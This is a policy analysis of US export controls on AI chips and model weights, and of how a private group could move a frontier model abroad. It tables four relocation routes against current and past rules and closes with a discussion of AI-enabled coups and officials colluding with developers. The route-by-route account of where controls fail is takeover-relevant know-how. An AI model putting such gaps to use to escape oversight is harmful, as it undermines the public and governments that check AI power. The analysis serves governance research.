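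Commerce could choose between facility inspections, statements from companies, and a "ping" that makes the chip signal its location, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). In one version of the ping, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a reply reaches a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal has traveled at most 2,000 kilometers round trip, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometers away. The chip must use a built-in secret key in its reply to identify itself.

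In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia staff told him privately that the company could meet them. Nvidia has since weakened that objection by announcing, on November 30, that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). The software sends data from the servers to Nvidia and already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). Nvidia has not given a deadline for installing it.

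The bill may lead to weaker checks than its supporters hope. The version that a House committee passed in March, as quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), gives Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and allows inspections to be merely "periodic". Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice. The inspection in the Super Micro case supports her concern.

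The Senate added the export-control bill to its version of the annual defense bill (The Korea Times, *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*, 2026). According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed on December 3, 2026, to keep the export-control bill in the final version, the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress still had to pass the defense bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

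Suppose a private group lawfully owns 4,000 chips in Zurich. A location check would confirm that the chips are where the seller said they would be, but it would not show whose model they run or how the weights got there. It could still give the US government a record of a cluster it might not otherwise know about, for example if the chips were shipped directly from Taiwan. If the group rented the chips instead, the check would identify the data center but not the tenant.

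### Reporting large clusters

Governments could also require owners of large computing clusters to declare them. In October 2023 President Biden ordered companies to report any cluster in the United States that could perform 10^20 operations a second, or roughly 100,000 H100s. Developers of very large models also had to report who owned and possessed the model weights and how the weights were protected. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before BIS had finished the regulation requiring regular reports.

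Malaysia is planning something similar. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centers would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The United States could ask other countries for such reports as a condition of selling them chips, much as BIS already requires monthly reports on shipments to American companies in Malaysia and four other countries.

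A reporting rule could reveal a good deal about a lawful group that wants to train new models. The group would have to declare its site, its owners and the size of its cluster, perhaps months before the chips started working. Officials could then ask what the group was planning or hold up further deliveries. But if the threshold were 100,000 H100s, a group with 4,000 could run a large business and a research program without reporting anything. A threshold of 1,000 would cover that group, along with many universities and ordinary companies. No realistic threshold would be low enough to cover the sixteen chips that can run one copy of a trillion-weight model.

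A duty to report who holds the weights would address the problem more directly. A developer's leaders would have to tell the government about a copy in Zurich or lie about it, and lying to the government is itself a crime. Officials would still need a log or an informant to expose the lie.

### Security duties for developers

BIS ended its security requirements for weights when it repealed the January 2025 rule. California's law on frontier AI, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized transfer, including by their own staff, but it doesn't set a standard they have to meet. Developers must report a theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death or injury, so the state might never learn that a faction had copied the weights.

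A stricter law could require two-person approval, tamper-proof logs and prompt reports of any unexplained copy. Such a law would probably be the most useful measure against a faction, because it would apply before the weights left. It would also catch some outside attackers, which gives developers a reason to accept it.

Measures against unauthorized transfers would largely not affect the leadership of a developer that lawfully owns its weights and chips, because any transfer the leadership approves is authorized. To constrain the leadership, the law would have to give a role to someone outside management. For example, an independent auditor could receive the logs directly, or the developer could need an outside party's agreement before sending weights abroad. Requiring that agreement would be close to creating a new export license, and it would give the outside party considerable power over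 the company's ordinary business.

### Do leaks make the controls useless?

If Epoch AI's upper figure is right, smugglers supplied most of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. Critics of chip controls could then argue that the controls mainly hurt honest sellers.

But export controls can be worth having even if some chips are smuggled. Epoch found that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. At the price in the Lui indictment, 12,500 servers with 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.5 billion, or $7 billion at double the price. The buyer would also have to gather them in small lots from sellers who might be arrested, and would not get the manufacturer's normal support.

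Smuggling has apparently not met Chinese demand for advanced chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that favors stricter controls, cites an estimate that Chinese companies wanted 1.8 million of Nvidia's H20 chips in a year. They would have had little reason to want so many deliberately weakened chips if they could easily get better ones. This evidence predates the 2025 restrictions on the H20, and smuggling grew that year, so the controls may be less effective now.

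If 1 percent of controlled chips leak, the recipients get 1 percent of the computing power, but a single leaked copy of a model's weights gives them the whole model, even if only one in a hundred people with access leaks it.

Suppose that 20 people can copy a model and each has a 1 percent chance of doing so in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one copy gets out is:

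1 − 0.99^20 = 18 percent in one year

1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent in five years

The 1 percent figure is invented, and good security could make the real one much smaller. But the calculation shows why a control on weights has to be almost perfect to last, while a control on chips does not.

An imperfect control on weights can still help by delaying the first leak. If the delay is two years, the people who get the copy may have a model that several competitors have already surpassed, perhaps with models whose weights anyone can download. The delay helps much less if the group takes its newest model on the day it leaves.

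## Host countries: what they can offer and how far US rules follow

A friendly government can give a relocating group work permits, public money and a site with enough electricity without US approval. It can also refuse to help American investigators. It usually can't supply advanced chips without that approval, because they remain under US jurisdiction abroad.

Some hosts could protect the group from prosecution better than others. The United States has extradition treaties with Britain, Japan and every EU country, but not with the United Arab Emirates or Saudi Arabia, though either could still hand someone over. Switzerland has a treaty, but Swiss law generally bars legal assistance for offenses against another country's trade or economic policy. In the 1980s the Swiss refused to extradite Marc Rich, a commodity trader whom American prosecutors had charged with tax evasion and illegal oil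 deals with Iran. A founder who had only ignored a license requirement might therefore be safe in Switzerland, but an engineer who had stolen her employer's model probably would not be, since theft is a crime in both countries.

### What the Gulf states agreed to

In May 2025, during President Trump's visit to the Gulf, the United States and the Emirates agreed to cooperate on AI and announced a 5-gigawatt data center campus in Abu Dhabi. Five gigawatts could power roughly two million of Nvidia's GB300 chips, at about 2 kilowatts each plus cooling. Reuters reported that the Emirates might import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42, the country's main AI company, and the rest to American companies' data centers there. Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi state, announced an order for 18,000 GB300s the same week as the Abu Dhabi announcement.

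The chips still needed US licenses, which could take months. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 of the UAE and Humain of Saudi Arabia to receive up to 35,000 GB300s each, or the equivalent, according to ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026). Both buyers had to meet security and reporting requirements in return. A full allotment could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days.

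The UAE also had to invest. In July 2026 it reaffirmed a promise to match its domestic AI spending with investment in US AI infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026). Few private groups could afford such terms, so a group that wanted a large cluster in the Gulf would need the host government to pay for its access.

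### Who can receive chips in the Emirates without a license

BIS's July 2026 list of approved organizations in the Emirates includes government agencies, but that approval does not extend to state-owned corporations or to the agencies' contractors and grantees, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). A ministry could buy 4,000 chips for its own work without a license. If it bought them for a relocated American developer that it had hired, the developer would probably count as an end user, and the shipment would need a license.

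The developer could instead ask to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce must decide within 30 days, after consulting the Secretary of State and the President's national security adviser. Even approved organizations remain subject to the limits on dangerous uses and recipients in Part 744 of the EAR, so BIS could still stop a delivery by letter. Similarly, National Law Review's *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE* (2026) notes that in most cases the July rule only gave the Emirates access to more license exceptions, each with its own conditions, rather than making controlled goods license-free as press reports said.

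The two approved Emirati companies, G42 and its affiliate Core42, must either become US companies or reapply to keep their approval past April 2027. G42 plans to become a US company with mostly American owners, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. A developer that moved to Abu Dhabi to escape American control and rented chips from G42 could therefore soon be renting them from a US company.

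BIS gave the Emirates this status partly because the country had fought alongside the United States against Iran. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, questioned whether helping in a war shows that a country can keep a data center secure. Critics also point to a deal in which Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser who controls G42, and others had agreed to pay $500 million for 49 percent of a cryptocurrency company started by the Trump family. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

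No other Middle Eastern state has the UAE's status, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology*. Saudi Arabia still needs a license for each export, though A&O Shearman reports that BIS reviews applications for countries in Saudi Arabia's group with a presumption of approval. Both governments would risk a great deal by taking in a developer that the US government wanted to keep, because they depend on the United States for weapons as well as chips, and BIS could quickly withdraw the favorable treatment.

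### Export law in Britain, the European Union and Japan

Britain, the EU countries and Japan have their own export laws, which would matter if the group later wanted to move again. Their control lists come largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement among about 40 states on which military and dual-use items to control. When BIS introduced ECCN 4E091 in January 2025, none of these potential hosts had an equivalent control on the weights of general-purpose models.

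All three can restrict exports of unlisted items that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to some military uses in embargoed countries. Their laws also cover files sent over a network. But under the rules of early 2025, a group in Paris would probably not have needed a French license to send an ordinary commercial model to Dubai.

A European government could change this on its own. EU law lets a member state control exports of unlisted items for reasons of public security, and the Netherlands used this power in 2023 to restrict exports of chip-making machines. A government could find the power harder to use against a group it had invited.

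Chips are more likely to need a license. Wassenaar members have long controlled fast computers, which they measure by their arithmetic on 64-bit numbers. They multiply the speed, in trillions of operations a second, by 0.9 for vector processors, which work on many numbers at once, and by 0.3 for other processors. A computer is controlled if its score exceeds 70. An H100 does about 34 trillion such operations a second, so even with the lower factor a server of eight scores:

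8 × 34 × 0.3 = about 82

Nvidia cut back 64-bit arithmetic in the B300 because AI developers hardly use it. A server with eight B300s does only about 10 trillion 64-bit operations a second, so it scores at most 9 and falls outside this control, although it trains models much faster. The EU added some advanced computing chips and equipment to its list in 2025, partly to keep up with such changes.

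Malaysia has gone further with American chips. Mondaq's *Post-Recission* reports that since July 14, 2025, Malaysia has required a permit to export high-performance US AI chips or move them through the country. A group that shipped its chips to Kuala Lumpur and later fell out with the Malaysian government could need permission from both Malaysia and the United States to take them elsewhere.

The permit does not cover models trained on the chips. According to the same article, engineers from one Chinese company took 80 terabytes of training data to Malaysia to train models on American chips there and bring the results home, which didn't require them to export any chips.

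### Governments that want AI developers

Many governments are trying to attract AI developers. The EU is funding large computing centers called AI gigafactories, and in 2025 OpenAI announced data center projects in Norway, Britain and the United Arab Emirates. OpenAI's projects give the host countries an American company's computers, while its headquarters stay in the United States. Taking in a whole developer against the US government's wishes would be much riskier for a host country, which could lose its own supply of chips.

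Few host countries could replace the US chips and partnerships they might lose. The National Law Review reports that the US and China account for roughly 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI. It finds that national AI programs in Europe, the Gulf, India, Japan and South Korea still rely on Nvidia hardware and mostly on American partners. France's Mistral is the only developer outside the US and China that analysts consistently describe as close to the frontier, but it also trains on Nvidia chips.

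A host might still decide that a frontier developer is worth the risk. It would gain tax revenue, skilled immigrants and a model that American officials could not easily switch off. But it could get some of these benefits with less trouble by funding a local company or running a Chinese open-weight model.

### US leverage over chips already abroad

The United States has no known way to switch off a chip in Zurich remotely. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. American officials would have to act through the companies that supply what the group still needs.

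First, US rules can restrict where the chips go next. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that US controls still apply to a chip after it is built into a foreign-made server. If the group's Swiss hosts became less friendly, it could send its chips to Britain without a license but would need one to send them to Saudi Arabia.

BIS also claims some power over the use and repair of installed chips. Its May 2026 guidance let legitimate data center operators keep using and servicing their chips only "until further notice", according to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). That wording suggests BIS thinks it could order them to stop. Its legal case would be strongest for chips shipped without a required license, since the EAR already forbid knowingly using or servicing unlawfully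 exported items. A group whose chips had reached Zurich lawfully would face much less legal risk.

US officials can also restrict a group's access to software. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* reports that in December 2024 BIS decided to treat the delivery of a software license key, the code that activates a program, as a new export of the program itself. If the group uses American software that needs a new key every year, BIS could stop the renewal by requiring an export license. This would be a nuisance for most groups but not a disaster, because CUDA, the Nvidia software that most AI programs rely on, is a free download that needs no key, and an installed version would keep working.

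Chips also break. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,384 H100s, it recorded about 200 interruptions in 54 days that it traced to faulty chips or their memory. If each of these had destroyed a chip, the yearly loss would have been about 8 percent. A group that began with 4,000 chips and could get no replacements would then have:

4,000 × 0.92^3 = about 3,100 after three years

The actual loss would probably be smaller, because many faults need only a restart or a repair. Even at this rate, the group could keep serving customers for years. The lack of newer chips would hurt it more, since its competitors would replace theirs with much faster ones.

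### Blacklisting the company or its host country

BIS can cut a company off from new chips by putting it on the Entity List. The fullest test of this power is Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and network equipment. BIS listed it in 2019 and a year later extended US control to chips that foreign factories made for it with American technology. TSMC stopped taking orders from Huawei, whose revenue fell by almost 30 percent in 2021. The company survived because it had large cash reserves, an enormous home market and a government willing to build a chip industry around it. A relocated developer in a small country would have few of these advantages.

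Washington could also pressure the host country by adding it to the list of destinations for which chip exports need a license. BIS did this to Vietnam, Egypt, Qatar, Saudi Arabia, the Emirates and other countries in October 2023, as Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* describes.

If BIS extended its license requirement for advanced chips to Switzerland because of one developer, every Swiss bank and university that wanted those chips would need a license too. The Swiss government might then press the developer to settle with Washington. But the requirement would cost Nvidia sales and anger an otherwise cooperative country, so US officials would probably try blacklisting the developer first.

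### Huawei's chips as an alternative

A group that expects to lose access to American chips might turn to Chinese ones. BIS tried to discourage this on May 13, 2025, with guidance on advanced chips from companies headquartered in China, Macau or other D:5 countries. According to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence*, BIS presumes that any such chip powerful enough to meet the 3A090 definition is subject to US jurisdiction. The guidance names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D but also covers other companies' chips.

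BIS argues that the foreign direct product rule probably covers the chips, so they needed a US license, which Huawei is unlikely to have had. By that reasoning, anyone who buys, finances, stores, moves or uses the chips may be dealing in unlawfully exported items. A company can ask BIS for permission, but a group that wants to escape US control is unlikely to ask.

This is a real threat for an American who moves to Zurich and trains a model on Ascend chips, because she may want to come home, where prosecutors could charge her. A foreign colleague who never visits the United States has less reason to worry, although BIS could still blacklist his employer. A week after the guidance appeared, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped to enforce it might break Chinese law.

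Politics may discourage hosts even more. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that her country would install 3,000 Huawei AI servers. Her office withdrew the statement within a day or so, after American officials noticed it.

Huawei's limited supply is another problem. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for customers in China. By its specifications, an Ascend 910C does about 800 trillion 16-bit operations a second, four-fifths as many as an H100, so 200,000 of them match roughly 160,000 H100s. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips implies a world total equivalent to about 22 million H100s at the end of 2025, and Huawei's output for the year would be less than 1 percent of that. Kessler had an interest in making Huawei look weak, but Bloomberg later reported that the company planned to make 600,000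 of its 910C chips in 2026, and even that would equal only about 2 percent of the end-2025 total.

A group would not need a large share, because four thousand Ascend chips could serve a model commercially. Huawei or the Chinese government might supply them for the prestige of hosting an American developer's work. The group would then depend on the Chinese government instead of the US government. It would also have to adapt its software, because programs written for Nvidia chips do not run on Ascend chips unchanged.

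Other countries offer no practical way to avoid US chip controls. Companies in Britain, Japan and South Korea have designed AI chips, but the foreign direct product rule covers nearly all of the most advanced ones. Exporters need no license to send slower chips to most countries, but a group would need many more of them for the same computing power.

### How China undid the sale of Manus

In 2026 the Chinese government tried to reverse the departure of Manus, a company whose AI agent carries out tasks such as market research and coding with little supervision. Its parent company, Butterfly Effect, started in China. After the American venture capital firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in 2025, the company closed its Chinese offices, laid off employees and moved to Singapore, according to China Money Network's *China Blocks Meta-Manus Deal Amid Tightened Investment Rules* (2026). In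 December, Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.

Accounts differ on how much of Manus had moved to Singapore. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* cites a New York Times report that the development teams were still in Beijing and Wuhan when Meta bought the company, but The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* reports that the headquarters and core team had gone to Singapore. Both may be partly right if some engineers stayed behind. The difference matters because a government can put far more pressure on staff who are still in the country.

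Chinese officials acted over several months:

- January 2026: the commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on export controls, technology transfers and outbound investment.
- March: the authorities barred two of the company's co-founders from leaving China.
- April: the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, prohibited the purchase and ordered the companies to undo it.
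- June: Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus, as Lee (2026), in *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny*, reported.
- August: Manus announced on the 11th that it would become independent again.

The commerce ministry had mentioned export controls, but the April order had a different legal basis. China prohibited the purchase under its security review system for foreign investment, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). The buyer was American, but the company it bought was by then based in Singapore, so it is not obvious why a Chinese investment review applied. According to IBTimes UK, Chinese law treats technology developed in China by Chinese teams as a domestic asset wherever the owner is registered. Officials may well have seen it that way, but the claim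 is very broad, and the commission's brief statement did not make that argument.

The order worked better than some people expected. A person familiar with the commission's thinking had told the Financial Times that the order was mostly a warning against similar deals, because a completed purchase is hard to reverse. Meta had already built Manus's technology into some of its own products, but the companies separated within four months. Manus also agreed to delete the data that some users had generated since December 29, 2025, the day Manus says Meta bought it.

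China reversed Meta's purchase of Manus, but the public evidence suggests it did not reverse the company's move abroad. Manus said in its August announcement that it was already preparing new features, according to ChinaTechNews' *Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal* (2026), and it still serves millions of users worldwide. None of these reports describes the company's staff or code returning to China. The order also could not take back what Meta's engineers had learned during their months of working with Manus.

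Its main effect may be on other founders. Duncan Clark, who runs a consultancy on China, told CNBC they would now know that "if you start in China, you stay in China". Founders could also respond by leaving before they have built anything officials would want to keep. China has since reportedly told its leading AI companies, including Moonshot AI and ByteDance, to get government approval before accepting American investment.

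### Where the comparison fails

The United States also reviews foreign investment and can undo a completed purchase. In 2019, a government committee pushed the Chinese owner of Grindr, a dating app, to agree to sell it. If an American developer's leaders sold the company to an Emirati fund, the same committee could intervene. But it generally has no authority over a transfer to a foreign company that Americans own and control, so leaders who founded their own company in Zurich might avoid its review.

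China was also able to keep two founders in the country without convicting them of anything, which American officials would find hard to do. The State Department can revoke a passport on national security grounds, and a judge can order a defendant to stay in the country before trial, but both require a reason that the person can challenge in court. Neither would help once a group's founders were in Zurich with their families.

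Officials could also put pressure on Meta, which earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese companies that advertise to customers abroad and could obey the order by giving up one small acquisition. When a group moves its own model, there is no foreign buyer to threaten, so officials would have to put pressure on its investors, chip suppliers or customers instead. Some of those might have as much to lose as Meta did.

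Manus also differed in its technology, because it built its agent largely on models from other developers, including Anthropic. Much of its value therefore lay in its staff and its place in a larger company. By contrast, anyone with a copy of a frontier model's weights can run the model even if its founders are stuck in another country.

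## Four ways a private group could relocate, tested against the rules

A private group could take a frontier model abroad in four main ways. A developer's leaders could openly copy the weights to a data center the company already runs in another country, or move the whole company. Insiders could secretly copy the weights and run them on rented foreign chips. Senior staff could leave with only what they know and build a new system abroad with newly bought chips.

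The table applies the rules to a developer headquartered in San Francisco and a closed, one-terabyte model whose training passed the January 2025 threshold. The destination is Zurich, and nobody involved has Chinese owners or customers. The table is based on the assumptions that the weights are EAR99, the label for unlisted items, and that a letter about weights would be worded like the one Anthropic received in June 2026.

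| Route | January 2025 text | Rules now | Rules now plus a letter | First to notice | Time to stop it | What remains if officials are late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders copy the weights to the company's own data center | No application if the site is secure | No application | License; the company would probably comply | The company's own staff | Minutes once the transfer starts | The full model and the chips at that site |
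| The company moves to Zurich | License for the weights, with a presumption of denial | No application | License; leaders already abroad might ignore it | Shareholders, staff, tax officials | Months for the company, minutes for the weights | The model, some of the staff, any chips already abroad |
| Insiders copy the weights in secret | License, which they would not seek | No export license, but theft is a crime | License, but the letter may not bind them | The developer's security staff | Possibly none | The model as it was on the day they copied it |
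| Staff leave and rebuild | License for more than about 1,700 H100s a year | No application | License for the chips, if BIS writes to the supplier | Chip suppliers, the former employer | Months or years | The chips already delivered and any model trained on them |

If the destination were London, License Exception AIA in the January 2025 text would also have spared the relocated company and the departing staff from applying for a license. The exception covered 19 places, including Britain but not Switzerland.

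Under current rules, none of the four routes requires permission from BIS. To stop a move, officials would have to rely on a letter, which works only if they learn of the plan in time and the recipient obeys.

### Copying the weights openly

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant to allow this kind of copy. In its January 2025 rule, it reasoned that American developers might need to build large clusters of chips abroad, and to store models there so they could serve foreign customers well.

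Even under that rule, BIS would have learned more about a new data center than about the model. A developer with a standing authorization to build data centers abroad had to notify BIS 180 days before sending chips to a new one, but the rule's preamble describes no similar notice for weights. Today the developer does not even have to tell BIS about a new site in Zurich.

Officials gain little from the leaders acting openly. Dozens of employees may know about the copy, but developers routinely keep copies in several places to serve customers, so nobody has a reason to report it.

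A letter would stop the transfer if it arrived beforehand, but even an hour's delay would leave the Zurich site with the complete model. BIS's licensing powers do not let it force a company to delete a lawfully exported copy. Officials could still demand deletion in negotiations, and they would have a good chance of getting it because the company's managers, most of its staff and probably most of its chips would still be in the United States.

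### Moving the whole company

The EAR do not require permission to move a headquarters, but other laws and commitments can slow a move. Shareholders usually have to approve it. Under a 2004 tax law, the United States generally keeps taxing a company as American if its old shareholders own at least 80 percent of the new foreign parent. A developer may also have promised to stay. When California's attorney general agreed in October 2025 not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring, he said the company had committed to remaining in the state. That commitment probably does more to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the country than anything in the EAR.

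Under the January 2025 rule, a company that moved to Zurich would have faced new license requirements even if it had left its weights in San Francisco. Because the San Francisco laboratory would then have had a Swiss parent, it would have lost the exemption for foreign employees and needed a license for each Indian or Chinese researcher on a work visa who used the weights.

The rule would also have limited the company's growth. A company from outside the 19 places could apply to become a "national validated end user", with an allowance of computing power in each country. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set this allowance at 633 million TPP (about 40,000 H100s) for early 2025, rising to 5.064 billion (about 320,000 H100s) in 2027. BIS wanted to keep these companies' clusters about 12 months behind the size it expected the most advanced models to need. The allowance was still generous,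 since 320,000 H100s could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in nine days.

None of this applies now. A Swiss developer can buy chips for Zurich or London without a license.

Moving the company's existing chips would be slow, because they are heavy and need a site with enough electricity. The company could instead leave them in Texas and use them from Zurich, since no chip would cross a border. But American courts and police could still reach the chips, so a group that left to escape the US government would depend on that government's tolerance for most of its computing power. Even if officials acted too late to keep the weights in the country, they would still have some leverage for months or years.

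### Copying the weights in secret

Insiders who took the weights without permission would have broken the January 2025 rule as well as the law against theft. The rule also required data center owners that received chips under License Exception AIA to certify that they would not, without BIS's permission, rent certain customers enough computing power to train a model above the threshold. These were customers located outside the 19 places, or with a headquarters or parent outside them. This limit would have made it harder for the insiders to train a successor, but running a copy of a trillion-weight model takes only about sixteen H100s.

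The export itself probably breaks no current export law. But the developer wants to help investigators, unlike when leaders move their own model. It can go to the police, sue in the host country for misuse of trade secrets and alert the data center. The data center's operator can end a rental within a day, whereas officials might need months to recover chips that a group owned.

Somebody has to discover the theft and then find the copy. In the Ding case, discovering the theft took Google about 19 months. The data center's operator is unlikely to notice, because its customer checks do not cover who owns the model a customer runs.

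A letter from BIS would add little, because it would go to the developer, which already wants to keep its weights, and employees who had agreed to steal them are unlikely to be deterred by one more offense.

If investigators act too late, the insiders still have the model as it was when they copied it. With a few chips, they can adapt it but cannot train a competitive successor. If competitors triple their training computation every year, after two years those competitors will use nine times as much as when the insiders left.

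### Leaving to rebuild

Senior staff who want to start again abroad face few legal obstacles. California voids most agreements that forbid employees to join or found a competitor. Export law would rarely stop the staff from using their former employer's training methods in Zurich, though the employer could sue over trade secrets.

They would need a great deal of money and time. At the price in the Lui smuggling indictment, 10,000 H100s in servers would cost about $350 million. After the trial runs, those chips would take nine and a half months to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. Even Elon Musk's xAI, which was exceptionally well funded, took about two years from its founding in 2023 to release a model of that size, Grok 3.

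Only the January 2025 text would have applied to the model the group built, through the foreign direct product rule for weights. BIS would also have had some warning. If the group were in London, BIS would have received a certification once the group's chip orders reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s. If it were in Zurich, the group would have needed BIS's approval for all but small orders.

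Today the group could order its chips for either city without asking permission. But officials would have months to react before the chips were running, and they could send instructions to Nvidia or the server maker instead of the group. Those companies plan to keep doing business in the United States and would almost certainly comply. BIS would still have to find an unacceptable risk, and a few engineers founding a competitor in Switzerland do not obviously present one.

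Officials could stop the rebuild far more easily than the secret copy, even though the rebuild is lawful today and the secret copy is a crime. This is because the departing staff still need something from American companies, while the insiders already have what they wanted.

### A structural argument

The results suggest a more general argument about export controls and private groups:

1. The controls depend mainly on where an item is going, the nationality of whoever receives it and what that person will do with it.
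2. A domestic group that wants power may raise no concern under any of these tests.
3. The controls therefore restrain such a group only incidentally, when it happens to need something that officials control for another reason.

The law itself provides good evidence for the first premise. The Export Control Reform Act targets items that would "make a significant contribution to the military potential of any other country" and so harm US security. Morrison Foerster describes the chip rules since October 2022 as part of an effort to limit the computing power available to companies headquartered in China. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it wanted to stop "certain foreign actors" from using American computing power against the United States.

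The January 2025 rule is a partial exception, because it required a license to send the largest closed models to anyone anywhere. But the recipient's nationality still mattered, because BIS used the location of the recipient's headquarters to decide who could skip the application and who would probably get a refusal.

The second premise is easiest to accept for a group that stays in the United States. If American citizens use their own company's model on servers in Texas, they export nothing. If they also keep a copy in Zurich, they are exporting it to their own company in a friendly country. The EAR do not restrict exports on the grounds that they will be used to take over a government, and no group would disclose that purpose on a license application.

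A group that employs foreign researchers, takes money from a Hong Kong investor or works on biological weapons would meet at least one of the tests, so the argument is only that a group *may* raise no concern.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) considered private actors in January 2025, when it warned that terrorists might obtain a model's weights, but it had outsiders in mind. It listed who could take advantage of a closed model: its original developer, people who negotiate access with developers or companies that deploy models, and thieves. It designed the control to keep models away from thieves and hostile countries, and noted without apparent concern that the most advanced closed models were "closely held by their developers".

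*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, such as soldiers and officials, and warns that AI systems could replace those people. Leaders might make an AI workforce loyal only to themselves, hide a secret loyalty in systems that other people rely on, or keep the most capable models for their own use.

An export control can make the last of these problems worse. After Anthropic withdrew its two models in June 2026, its American managers and engineers could lawfully have kept using them inside the company, because the order restricted only foreigners. There is no sign that they did anything improper, but the order did not address what a developer's own leaders might do with a model that nobody else could use.

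Reddie argues that rules governing who may use a model turn private companies into gatekeepers, though their commercial incentives don't necessarily match the public's interests. If the company's leaders are themselves the group that worries the government, they would be checking their own conduct under such rules.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but an incidental effect may still be strong. There are two reasons to think that a control BIS designed against China might also hold back an American group.

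### Does the need for chips hold a group back?

A group abroad needs new chips to keep up, whatever its motives, and almost all the good ones are under US jurisdiction. This is a serious limit over several years. If the group cannot buy new chips, competitors soon have better models, and it loses the exclusive access to powerful AI that *AI-enabled coups* warns about.

In Switzerland or Britain, however, companies can buy the chips without a license, so this dependence restrains them only if officials decide to use it. The January 2025 rule did better outside the 19 places, because its limits on computing power applied automatically. BIS could have kept a Swiss company a year behind without suspecting it of anything. But the rule set no such limit for a company that moved to London or stayed in California.

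A group might also not need to keep up. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that models with the hacking skills of Anthropic's Mythos make some kinds of coup more plausible, mainly because fewer people can now cause targeted disruption. If so, a group could do a lot of damage with the model it already has, long before a lack of new chips limited it. But disrupting a government is much easier than replacing it, and a group that wanted to hold power for years would probably need more computing power than it could take with it.

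### Can officials step in anyway?

Officials can act against the group without a rule that describes it. They can send a letter, put a company on the Entity List or refuse a license, and they can act quickly, as when the June order took effect within hours. This discretion is the strongest reply to the structural argument. Nobody could write a regulation for every dangerous motive, so it makes sense to let officials act on cases that no one foresaw.

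But officials have to know about the plan and name a risk that the regulations recognize. Even then, they can restrict only exports and related transfers. A letter cannot stop a company's American leaders from using their own model in Texas, however alarming their intentions. The government would need other laws for that, such as criminal conspiracy law.

Officials can also change how they use their discretion. The Bureau of Industry and Security eased its policy on chip exports to China in January 2026 without a new act of Congress. If officials can relax the rules that quickly for the country they worry about most, they can do so for a domestic company too.

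### If the officials are allies of the group

Discretion protects the public only if officials are willing to use it against the group. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar include both heads of state and leaders of AI companies among the people who might attempt an AI-enabled coup, and the two could work together. Friendly officials could approve a developer's licenses, add it to the list of organizations that may receive chips in the Emirates, or restrict a rival's models by letter. Nothing public shows that officials have made such a bargain with any developer, but that leaves open what would prevent one.

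An ally at the Commerce Department might be able to help the group simply by not acting. If officials learned that a developer was moving its model abroad and chose not to send a letter, hardly anyone could challenge them. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. More recently, officials declined to enforce the January 2025 rule for 18 months, and GAO could not make them enforce it.

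The features that make a letter fast also reduce the number of people who would have to agree to misuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent the June order without consulting other departments, did not have to publish its evidence and faced little review in court. BIS attributed the November 2026 rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so a few people close to the President can apparently decide what the agency does.

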